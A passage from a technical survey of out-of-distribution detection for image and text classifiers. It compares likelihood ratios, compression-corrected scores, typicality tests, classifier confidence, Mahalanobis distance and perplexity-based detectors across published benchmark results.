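GC-content is a nuisance when the goal is to find new bacteria, but the background is the whole signal when the goal is to detect that a classifier of film reviews is now receiving book reviews. The garment on patterned cloth shows how the ratio handles such a shift. Likelihood responds strongly, since the picture takes 300 bits to encode instead of 155. The log ratio stays at 100, the same as for an ordinary picture, so a detector based on it would not flag the shift. Using the ratio therefore improves the detection of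 new classes but removes the sensitivity needed to detect a background shift.

In practice the removal may be incomplete, since it depends on both models assigning the new background the same probability. Random substitutions expose the second model to a wider range of values, so it might encode the patterned cloth at only 2 bits per pixel. The log ratio would then fall from 100 to 50, and some of the signal would remain. Ren and colleagues tuned their CIFAR-10 detector on greyscale copies of CIFAR-10, which differ from the originals only in the background, so they chose settings that keep some sensitivity to colour. Their reported tests do not measure how much of that sensitivity remains.

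What cancels in the ratio therefore depends on the choice of second model, and likelihood ratios between language models involve the same choice. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a ratio optimal for one shift has less power to detect others.

### Simple images score high

Black pixels are easy to predict, which suggests that simple images in general may receive high likelihoods. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and used it to score a dozen image collections. Single-colour images ranked as the most probable, followed by three collections of greyscale images with large black areas. Random noise ranked last, below traffic signs and other colourful photographs.

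To test the effect of complexity, they took images of pure noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, from single pixels up to the whole 32 × 32 frame. The likelihood rose with each step. But averaging random values also shrinks their variance, which Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed as the cause, so the test doesn't fully separate the two explanations. MNIST is better evidence for complexity. Its mostly black images have some of the highest likelihoods of all, and the variance argument doesn't apply to them because it assumes equal averages, while MNIST's average is very different from CIFAR-10's.

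Serrà and colleagues measured complexity by the size of the file that a lossless compressor such as PNG produces. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was stronger than −0.9, whichever compressor they used. File size alone would thus have served almost as well as the generative model for ranking images. They subtract it from the model's score:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

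Here $L(x)$ is the compressed size, both terms are in bits per dimension, and a high $S$ marks an input as OOD. $S$ is also a likelihood ratio, since a compressor that encodes an image in $L$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$. The compressor replaces the second model that Ren and colleagues had to train, and it needs no tuning.

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

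| Images to detect | Glow, before | Glow, after | PixelCNN++, before | PixelCNN++, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction removes the reversals on simple images. CIFAR-100 is harder because its small photographs are much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of object, so the shift is close to purely semantic. PixelCNN++ does little better than guessing on it, with or without the correction. Glow's 73.6% overstates the detector's performance, because the comparison images were the ones the model had trained on. Even CIFAR-10 images it had not seen reach 61.8% against them.

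File size depends mostly on background features such as texture, noise and empty space. Subtracting it should make the score less sensitive to a shift that mainly makes pictures busier or plainer, for the same reason that the ratio misses the patterned cloth.

### The typical set and two-sided scores

Some researchers accepted the high likelihoods as correct and blamed the detection rule instead. In their view, a house number really could have a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs and still almost never occur, because the region it lies in is tiny. Their remedy is the typicality test described earlier, which flags inputs outside the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall. It uses a two-sided score:

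$$\left|-\log p(x)-\hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. On the averages reported by Nalisnick and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training images cost 3.386 bits per dimension. New CIFAR-10 images are 0.08 bits away from that and SVHN images about 1.0, so the score would separate this pair well.

Zhang and colleagues reject the reasoning behind the score. Their example is a series of 100 independent draws, each of which gives a one with probability 75% and a zero otherwise. A series of 100 ones is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular series with 75 ones. It still lies outside the typical set, because there are so many series with about 75 ones that one of them nearly always turns up. But one could replace a single ordinary series in the set with the all-ones series. The new set would be just as small and slightly more probable in total,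 so the typical set's small size and high probability can't be the reason for calling the all-ones series anomalous. Li and colleagues add that typicality depends on what one measures. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the centre is highly atypical in its distance from the origin but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates.

These objections show that the typical set has no special status, but the score is still usable. It makes sense to flag the all-ones series if it probably came from a jammed machine. However, the score misses mixed shifts in which unfamiliar content lowers the density and a plain background raises it, leaving the total near the average.

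### Misestimated models

Zhang and colleagues think the models assign the wrong probabilities to images from other datasets. They argue that no one would expect to draw an image of a house number from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, even with unlimited draws, so its correct probability is zero. They grant that nobody can test this assumption.

A model can make such an error and still generate good pictures of animals and vehicles, as their arithmetic shows. Suppose the training distribution covers a million images with equal probability, $10^{-6}$ each, and the foreign collection contains 10,000 others. A model that wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the foreign images gives each of them $10^{-2}/10^4=10^{-6}$ and leaves each training image with $0.99\times10^{-6}$. Every foreign image is then slightly more probable than every training image, but 99 of every 100 pictures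 that the model generates are still correct, and its average log-likelihood on ID images drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. With 100 foreign images, assigning them 0.01% of the probability is enough to make each one more probable than any training image.

This could apply to real collections if smooth pictures occupy a much smaller space than textured ones. That is plausible because there are far more ways to arrange a texture than a plain surface. It also fits the findings on variance, black pixels and file size, which all describe where the models put their excess probability. Misestimation would explain why that excess is an error. Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to give low density to particular foreign images, and its likelihood on ID images could remain high. The architecture can therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training finds, but their training needed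 examples of the foreign images, which developers usually lack.

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to argue that a better density model can be a worse detector, which would mean that misestimation is not the whole problem. ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model has its peak at 0 and gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it also flags ID values far to the left. A model with its peak very far to the left fits the data very badly, but it ranks values only by how far right they lie, and its AUROC is about 92%.

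Experiments on real models showed the same conflict. Distorting the covariance of a Gaussian model of an ImageNet classifier's activations worsened the model's fit but improved its detection of new classes. Among models of celebrity faces built with RealNVP, a relative of Glow, those with the highest likelihood were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion transformer, a more modern kind of image generator, was trained on ImageNet. It detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures, which it could often reconstruct from noisy copies although it had never trained on them.

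The two groups assume different kinds of shift. Zhang and colleagues consider collections that don't overlap, for which a perfect density model is a perfect detector. They agree that a worse model can detect better when the distributions overlap, and they show this in an experiment that treats one Glow model as the true distribution. That model detected faces with an AUROC of 96%, while a poorly trained imitation of it reached 98%. The distributions overlap in many background shifts. For example, some sentences could come from either a film review or a book review, so improving the language model would not guarantee better detection.

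According to Li and colleagues, the level of detail at which a density model works is a further difficulty. Suppose the training data contain a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats. A model that learns the frequency of each breed makes every dog look a hundred times as anomalous as every cat, which is useless to someone looking for other species. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter before using a density to measure them.

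### No score works for every shift

Zhang and colleagues prove that the decision is unavoidable. A detector gives each input a single score and can't tell apart inputs with the same score. Moving probability between such inputs in the training distribution produces a different distribution of inputs but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. At any threshold, the detector therefore flags the same proportion of shifted inputs as of in-distribution inputs, which is no better than guessing. This holds for any score, even one computed from perfect knowledge of the training distribution, as long as enough inputs share their score with others.

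Their example uses a two-dimensional Gaussian. They flip the sign of one coordinate in two of the four quadrants, so that every point ends up in the upper right or the lower left. The change is obvious in a plot. But the density depends only on the distance from the centre, which flipping a sign doesn't change, so a density detector has an AUROC of 50%. The two-sided score also fails because it is computed from the same density.

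The proof does not show that the undetectable shifts are likely to occur. For confidence detectors, however, one of them is the familiar pure background shift, which changes inputs without changing the confidence an ideal classifier gives them.

### Classifiers respond to sketches more than to new objects

Real classifiers are more sensitive to the background than ideal ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested detectors built on networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Earlier collections of "new" objects often came from other sources, and so also differed in style, or contained familiar objects under another name. They therefore picked 637 unfamiliar classes from the larger collection that ImageNet comes from and removed ambiguous cases such as violas, which people can hardly tell from the familiar violins. The remaining 31,807 images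 represent a semantic shift with little background shift. For the opposite case, they used blurred or noisy photographs, artistic renditions, and sketches of familiar classes.

They then measured how often a new object looks more anomalous than a familiar one in an unfamiliar style. The table shows some of their AUROCs, averaged over 13 networks. In every column, the OOD inputs are new objects.

| Detector | Against ordinary photographs | Against corrupted photographs | Against renditions | Against sketches |
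|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy score | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector scores a sketch of a familiar object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unfamiliar one in 69% of pairs. MSP is the least affected of the three detectors, but sketches still change its scores. If it scored them like ordinary photographs, its figure in the last column would be close to 80%.

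This goes against the prediction that a background shift doesn't affect confidence, but the prediction's conditions don't hold for sketches. Fur and metal help to identify an animal or a car, so they are part of the task signal by Arora and colleagues' definition. A sketch leaves them out, which removes much of the evidence the classifier uses, even though the label stays the same.

Further tests support the finding. Yang and colleagues compared renditions and new objects that were equally far from the nearest ImageNet photograph, as measured by a separate network. The energy score and two other recent detectors were still better at flagging the renditions than the new objects. In another test, zooming in on a picture of an ostrich had little effect on MSP, since the classifier remained 98% confident. But ViM, a recent detector, ranked the picture as more normal than 99% of the new objects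 before the zoom and only 61.6% after it.

The last test used networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so a sound detector should perform at chance. The detectors performed at chance on new objects, but they rated blurred photographs as anomalous and noisy ones as normal. Part of their response to corruption therefore comes from the network's structure rather than from training.

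### What confidence and feature distance measure

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment will turn these scores into real OOD detectors, because training a classifier doesn't require it to learn what separates its classes from everything else. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

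To measure how much of the error comes from this cause, they built an oracle detector, a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD activations. They attribute the oracle's remaining errors to indistinguishable features, meaning that the network's activations don't capture the difference. Another share of the error comes from irrelevant features, which only add noise to the distance. They recovered the more than 10 percentage points lost to these features, as described earlier, by using only the directions most useful for the OOD data. In vision transformers, a newer type of network, irrelevant features accounted for nearly all of the removable error. Even in a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data, indistinguishable features caused a loss of more than 5 percentage points on the new objects from ImageNet-OOD.

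The oracle is only an approximate limit. Its boundary is flat, whereas Mahalanobis distance uses a curved one and could in principle detect a change in spread that the oracle misses.

Confidence, which measures doubt about the label, fails in a different way. A classifier gives low confidence to an ordinary photograph that shows two familiar objects, because either label could apply. Li and colleagues found that confidence-type scores separated such photographs from images of new objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also label many images of striped patterns with high confidence. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, a threshold on MSP that passed 95% of ID images also passed 66.5% of the OOD ones.

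One of their tests, on text, comes close to a pure background shift. The model was trained on many genres of writing to classify whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on the same task with sentences from image captions. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, MSP accepted 95.6% of the new ones, which is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues point out that developers build and train image classifiers to give the same predictions when an object moves or the lighting changes. The better this works, the less those predictions can show about a background shift. Training a network to be unsure about a set of outlier images improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under a background shift.

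### The case for classifier-based detectors

An operator may care more about whether the classifier's answer is right than about where the input came from. Yang and colleagues scored the same detectors on this, counting an image as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong, as it must with new objects. MSP was the best of the nine detectors in every comparison. Among ordinary photographs and new objects, it separated failures from correct answers with an AUROC of 86.9%, against 65.9% for Mahalanobis distance. When sketches replaced the ordinary photographs, the figures were 76.8% and 51.0%. MSP can thus pass many of the sketches that the classifier recognises and hold back many of those it doesn't, whereas a detector that flagged every sketch would hold back the recognised ones too.

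Newer detectors mostly do worse than MSP by this measure, even when they seem better at detecting new classes. The best one gained only 0.9 percentage points over MSP on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues examined where the 0.7-point gain of another detector, Max-Logit, came from. Max-Logit ranked new objects almost exactly as MSP did, but it rated misclassified ordinary photographs as more normal. This raises the score for detecting new classes but makes the detector worse at catching errors.

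Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks with broader training also help. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, MSP wrongly accepted 83.2% of the new objects in a small network and 56.2% in the largest transformer they tested. Across 54 networks, more accurate classifiers were generally better at detection. Some of the best results came from networks pretrained on data that included the larger ImageNet collection. The new objects were drawn from that collection, so they may not have been new to these networks.

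## Comparisons on text from a different domain or style

Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained network too. In 2021, Arora and colleagues compared such a classifier with a language model on pairs of real datasets. Their confidence detector used the MSP of RoBERTa, a pretrained network that they fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled ID examples. To compute perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on the same texts without the labels. Both models have between 110 and 120 million parameters, so neither had a size advantage.

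### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Twelve of the pairs are background shifts. Six of these use reviews labelled positive or negative: SST-2 (film reviews of one or two sentences), IMDB (film reviews of a paragraph or so) and Yelp (reviews of businesses). The other six use SNLI, MNLI and RTE, three collections for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The last column below gives the change in the classifier's accuracy from the ID data to the new data, in percentage points.

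| ID data | New data | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP | ID inputs flagged by perplexity at 95% recall | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 8.6% | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 5.2% | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | 17.0% | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 3.1% | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | 36.2% | −5.0 |
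| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 19.1% | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | 14.7% | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 62.5% | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | 64.3% | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | 70.9% | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 93.2% | −8.3 |

Perplexity has the higher AUROC on 11 of the 12 pairs, all except MNLI to RTE. Its two lowest AUROCs both come from the detector fitted to MNLI. This is probably because MNLI covers ten genres of writing, which leaves fewer backgrounds unfamiliar to a language model fitted to it.

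The two semantic-shift pairs gave the opposite result. On news stories, with the five most frequent topics as ID and 36 others as OOD, MSP beat perplexity by 78.9% to 60.2%. On DBPedia encyclopedia entries, with four classes as ID, MSP won by 88.8% to 75.4%. There is much less evidence for this half of the finding, and at 95% recall, perplexity gave fewer false alarms than MSP on DBPedia.

Arora and colleagues also split MNLI by genre and tested all 20 ordered pairs of fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel writing. Perplexity outperformed MSP on every pair, with AUROCs from 60.6% to 92.7%, compared with 45.3% to 59.2% for MSP. The results depended a good deal on which genre in a pair the detector was fitted to. A detector fitted to fiction reached 81.6% on *Slate*, but one fitted to *Slate* reached only 60.6% on fiction, perhaps because magazine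 articles are more varied.

Real domains differ in many ways at once, so the team also built a background shift of adjustable size. They appended between 25 and 200 words of Wikipedia text to SST-2 reviews to make ID inputs, and the same amount of text from online comments to make OOD inputs. Perplexity detected the shift better as the appended text grew longer, while MSP's performance changed much less. The reviews are short, so the longer inputs were mostly background, which favors a score that averages over tokens. To test semantic shift in a similar way, the team moved news topics from ID to OOD ten at a time, and MSP improved as more topics moved.

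The larger RoBERTa classifier mentioned earlier, about three times the size, narrowed the gap with a similarly enlarged GPT-2 on IMDB against Yelp, but size made little difference on the news topics. Perplexity's advantage may therefore depend partly on the classifier being small.

### A fair AUROC with an unusable threshold

The detector separates Yelp reviews from IMDB film reviews with an AUROC of 77.9%, but at the threshold that catches 95% of the Yelp reviews, it also flags 70.2% of the IMDB reviews. Even if one review in ten came from Yelp, about seven in eight flagged reviews would be from IMDB.

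This pair is not unusual. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 77.9% implies a false alarm rate of about 71% at 95% recall. The rate is still 43% at an AUROC of 90%, and falls to 5% only at 99%. If the threshold were instead set so that only 1% of film reviews exceeded it, it would catch about 11% of the Yelp reviews under the same assumption.

By this measure, few of the background shifts were easy to detect. With perplexity, the false alarm rate stayed below 10% on only three of the twelve pairs, all involving SST-2, whose snippets differ from the other reviews in length and format as well as subject. On 15 of the 20 genre pairs, detecting 95% of the texts from the new genre meant also flagging more than half of those from the familiar genre.

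### What the detections were worth

The SST-2 classifier had an error rate of 5.6% on Yelp reviews, slightly lower than its 6.2% on SST-2's film reviews, the domain it was trained on. Perplexity detected the shift to Yelp almost perfectly, but a system that withheld its answer on every flagged Yelp review would withhold about 94 correct answers for every six wrong ones. An operator who found the Yelp error rate unacceptable could not justify using the classifier on film reviews either.

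The shift from SNLI to RTE was far more harmful. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points to 67.5%, so nearly a third of the answers were wrong. Suppose that a wrong answer is $c$ times as bad as passing an input to a person. Abstaining is then better when the error rate exceeds $1/c$, which requires $c$ to be above about 3 for RTE and about 18 for Yelp.

MSP was better at detecting the shifts that reduced accuracy most. On the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, its AUROC was between 75.6% and 85.9%, and on the other seven it was between 45.1% and 67.1%. Arora and colleagues explain that a well-calibrated classifier is also confident about the unfamiliar inputs that it gets right. Some of MSP's apparent failures to detect a background shift therefore occurred where the shift did little harm. Perplexity's AUROC did not follow the loss of accuracy in this way. It was 98.7% where the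 classifier lost nothing and 68.0% where it lost 8.3 points. Twelve pairs built from six datasets are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the image experiments in which MSP was the best detector of wrong answers.

### Adapting to a new domain or abstaining on it

Arora and colleagues base their case for domain adaptation on the many dataset pairs where accuracy held up. But the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much adaptation could help, since some datasets are harder than others. It would be fairer to compare the classifier's accuracy on the new data with that of a classifier trained on that data from the start.

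| ID data | New data | Accuracy on the new data | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 88.9% | 93.8% |
| SNLI | RTE | 67.5% | 75.1% |

Training on Yelp would remove about two thirds of the errors there, even though nothing had appeared to go wrong. Training on RTE would remove less than a quarter of its errors, because RTE is difficult even for a classifier trained on it. Extra data can still help on RTE, since the MNLI classifier reached 76.5% without training on it. But the figures suggest adapting to Yelp and, if errors would have serious consequences, abstaining on RTE. Neither adapting nor abstaining would help much on the 20 genre pairs, where accuracy never fell by more than 6.4 points and training on the new genre would have added at most 4.8.

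Adaptation usually requires data from the new domain. Detection has to work without it, so it can guard against shifts nobody foresaw. Arora and colleagues consider this more important in fields such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction does more harm than a missing one. The two approaches can also work together, since a developer would want to collect and label the inputs that a detector flags.

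An unfamiliar background can matter even when the classifier handles it correctly. In *BARLE*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe a manufacturer that wants to know what customers think of a product's design. Many online reviewers complain about delivery or the shop's service instead. A sentiment classifier may label these complaints correctly, but counting them would mislead the manufacturer about the product.

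Abstaining can also affect some people more than others. Arora and colleagues discuss a dataset of online comments in which a toxicity classifier was much less accurate on comments mentioning certain demographic groups. A detector that recognised such comments could send them to a human moderator, but the researchers warn that it would also let someone single out those groups for worse treatment.

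### Training a classifier to keep background features

Training a classifier only on labels does little to make it retain background features, so Duan and colleagues designed BARLE to encourage this. BARLE makes an altered copy of each training text that is meant to change the background but keep the meaning needed for the task. It hides a random word, uses DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, to predict replacements, and samples one of the 100 most likely. It repeats this until it has replaced a set share of the text. For example, the review "the movie is brilliant, really" became "the decor is clean, flawless".

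The classifier then trains on a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{sem}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{back}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the label. $L_{\mathrm{sem}}$ pulls together the activations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. $L_{\mathrm{back}}$ separates originals from altered copies in the same way, so the activations encode whether a text has the familiar background. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 1.5 and 2.0. MSP, Mahalanobis distance or another score can then be computed from the network as usual.

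Duan and colleagues tested BARLE on eight background shifts with the larger RoBERTa. For a topic classifier trained on questions from Yahoo! Answers and tested on news stories, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 88.8% to 96.0%. For Amazon reviews against IMDB, it rose from 53.7% to 80.3%. MSP gained only 5.1 and 1.8 points on the same pairs, as expected, since it discards most of the information in the activations. An ablation on the topic task confirmed that the background loss produced most of the gain. Averaged over four scores, AUROC was 78.0% with neither added loss, 79.2% with the semantic loss alone and 84.3% with the background loss alone. Accuracy on ID data hardly changed.

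Similar domains remained difficult to tell apart. With book reviews as ID data and DVD reviews as OOD data, BARLE raised the Mahalanobis detector's score only from 57.1% to 66.5%. The altered copies also don't always keep the original meaning. In one published example, a complaint about a disappointing film became a sentence about a break and a limited budget that expressed no disappointment. Duan and colleagues checked that the copies had about the same overall distribution of sentiment as the originals, but this does not show that each copy kept the sentiment of its original.

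In the same experiments, GPT-2's perplexity had a lower AUROC than the MSP of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa on six of the eight pairs, including Yahoo! Answers against news (59.6% versus 69.6%). This RoBERTa was about three times the size of GPT-2, so the comparison was uneven, but the result fits the earlier finding that a larger classifier narrows the gap. The breadth of the training data probably matters too. The Amazon collection covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, and a GPT-2 model fitted to it had an AUROC of 50.4% on IMDB, no better than guessing.

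### Features before and after fine-tuning

A pretrained network's activations already contain a lot of information about style and format. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affects this information. They ran the Mahalanobis detector on RoBERTa's activations before and after fine-tuning, and compared it with MSP and perplexity on four background shifts and four semantic shifts. The background shifts were between SST-2 and IMDB, and between tweets and Wikipedia comments for toxic language detection, with each pair tested in both directions.

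The table shows the average share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues' false alarm rates use the opposite convention, so they are not comparable with these.

| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Perplexity | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned activations | 81.0% | 33.9% |
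| Mahalanobis, pretrained activations | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% |

The ranking of MSP and perplexity reverses between the two columns, as it did in 2021. But the Mahalanobis detector beats perplexity by a wide margin on background shift when it uses the network from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes it much better at detecting new classes but much worse at detecting new backgrounds.

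To find out why, Chen and colleagues saved copies of RoBERTa at intervals while training it to classify sentiment in SST-2. They then trained small classifiers on each copy's activations to predict two properties unrelated to sentiment: sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As sentiment accuracy rose, both predictions and the detection of IMDB reviews became less accurate. The network was evidently losing information about the form of the text. A gentler training schedule, which fits the output layer before changing the rest of the network, cut the share of background-shifted inputs that went undetected from 81% to 60%, but raised the share for new-class inputs from 34% to 42%.

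The remedy, called GNOME, keeps both versions of the network and averages their distances:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}+\frac{D_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{ft}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{ft}}$ are the Mahalanobis distances before and after fine-tuning, and the means and standard deviations come from ID validation data. The rescaling matters because the two distances can differ greatly in size. Suppose $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ averages 700 with a standard deviation of 50, and $D_{\mathrm{ft}}$ averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10. A text in an unfamiliar style might have distances of 850 and 20, while a text from a new class might have distances of 700 and 50. GNOME gives each text a score of 1.5. Averaging the unscaled distances gives 435 and 375, compared with 360 for a typical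 ID text, so ordinary variation in $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ would hide the new class.

GNOME performs slightly worse than the best specialised detector in each column. It is most useful when the type of shift is unknown or when both types occur together. GNOME let through 13.0% of inputs from entirely different tasks, compared with 17.9% for the detector with pretrained activations.

Results under background shift also varied widely around the average from one dataset to another. With pretrained activations, almost no IMDB review passed a detector fitted to SST-2. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone would separate them. On the toxicity data, 44.4% of Wikipedia comments passed a detector fitted to tweets, and 73.7% of tweets passed one fitted to the comments. Perplexity was close to useless in both cases, with 94.5% and 96.8% passing. Detectors using pretrained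 activations from the larger RoBERTa missed more background-shifted inputs, and the average share that passed rose from 29.9% to 58.7%.

*FLatS* (2023) makes a broader criticism of distance detectors, that they estimate only the ID half of the likelihood ratio. It adds an estimate of the OOD half, computed from a network's features. With language models, the OOD probability can come from a model that developers often already have.

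### The ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base

A language model pretrained on the web gives high probability to text that resembles common web text, so its perplexity measures how ordinary a text is in general. A plain news report has low perplexity under such a model whether the system's task data are news reports, contracts or film reviews, because the model has no information about the task. Fine-tuning on the task data makes the model more specific to the task, but the model still tends to give common text high probability.

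Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, remove this general component by dividing the probability under the base model, $p_\theta$, by the probability under the fine-tuned model, $p_{\theta'}$:

$$S(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}, \qquad -\log p_{\theta'}(x) = -\log p_\theta(x) + \log S(x)$$

The second equation rearranges the first to split a text's surprisal under the fine-tuned model into how unusual the text is in general and how much fine-tuning has lowered or raised its probability. A high $S$ marks a text as OOD. An invented example of a model fine-tuned on contracts shows why the split matters.

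| Text | Bits per token, base model | Bits per token, fine-tuned model | Log ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine contract | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Contract full of Latin and rare names | 6.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Plain news report | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The fine-tuned model's perplexity is 5.7 for the routine contract, 11.3 for the news report and 32 for the difficult contract, so a perplexity detector would flag the difficult contract first. A detector that uses the ratio would score the two contracts alike and flag only the news report.

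This ratio has the same form as the one Ren and colleagues used to cancel the ID background, but it keeps what the model learns about the style of contracts during fine-tuning, because a general language model has not specialised in that style. In principle, it should therefore respond to a change of domain as well as a change of meaning.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of openly available language models. With newsgroup posts as ID data and SST-2 reviews as OOD data, the ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 100%, while plain likelihood scored 0.8%. This comparison exaggerates the ratio's advantage, because plain likelihood has the length bias that perplexity mostly removes, and newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 reviews. On three collections of requests to digital assistants, with unfamiliar kinds of request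 as OOD data, the same model's ratio scored 91.7% to 99.4%, and likelihood scored 82.1% to 96.0%. By the team's definitions, the first test combines background and semantic shift and the second contains only semantic shift, so neither isolates a change of background.

The ratio did worse than likelihood on some spam. For text messages, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell from 96.0% with likelihood to 86.6% with the ratio. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues note that spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. Both models assign misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels that evidence. The base model is a good reference only if the OOD text is ordinary language from another domain. When the team fine-tuned the second model on examples of spam, the AUROC rose to nearly 100%, but that requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD text to expect.

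Short questions caused a different failure. The ratio should identify general-knowledge questions as outside the field of a model specialised in mathematics, but when computed on the question alone, it had an AUROC of 21.4% for one set of such questions and 13.0% for another. The team therefore computed the ratio on the specialised model's answer instead. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated a percentage and answered 30. Computed on answers, the ratio scored 63.8% and 61.4% on the two sets, and it did much better for a model specialised in law, at 90.8% and 88.8%. However, the system must generate an answer before it can decide whether to withhold it.

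### Which findings hold for larger and newer models

Model size changed how well some of these detectors work. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report that the same ratio did worse than a competing method in a 2022 study using GPT-2, but better than that method when they used much larger models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested distance and confidence detectors on four sizes of the LLaMA language model, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis detector separated SST-2 reviews from texts for other tasks with an AUROC of at least 99.1% at every size. MSP scored between 77.6% and 93.9%, partly because a model that has not learned the task often fails to produce the class names.

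Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning harmed distance detectors less when the model learned to write out the label as text than when they attached a separate classification layer. Training the model to write labels may avoid the trade-off that Chen and colleagues measured. But Liu and colleagues left IMDB out of the OOD data for SST-2 because both are sentiment tasks, which removed the background shift needed to test this. They also did not test perplexity.

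The 2021 finding that confidence responds weakly to a new background has held up best. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues with sentence pairs from image captions, MSP did no better than guessing, much like its 56.1% from MNLI to SNLI. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a more worrying case with a classifier that decides whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. In each of ten rounds, the researchers left one domain of writing out of training and tested on it. Accuracy fell well below the ID level every time, yet 99.4% of the predictions had a confidence of at least 95%, so a detector that flagged anything less confident would have flagged 60 of 10,000 texts. Confidence stayed high despite the drop in accuracy, whereas Arora and colleagues' results suggested that it falls when a shift does damage.

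Perplexity's results in experiments by Duan and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues make it much less certain that it is the best detector of background shift. None of these newer studies repeats the original comparison of perplexity and confidence on matched domains with a current large language model, so the result at that scale is unknown.

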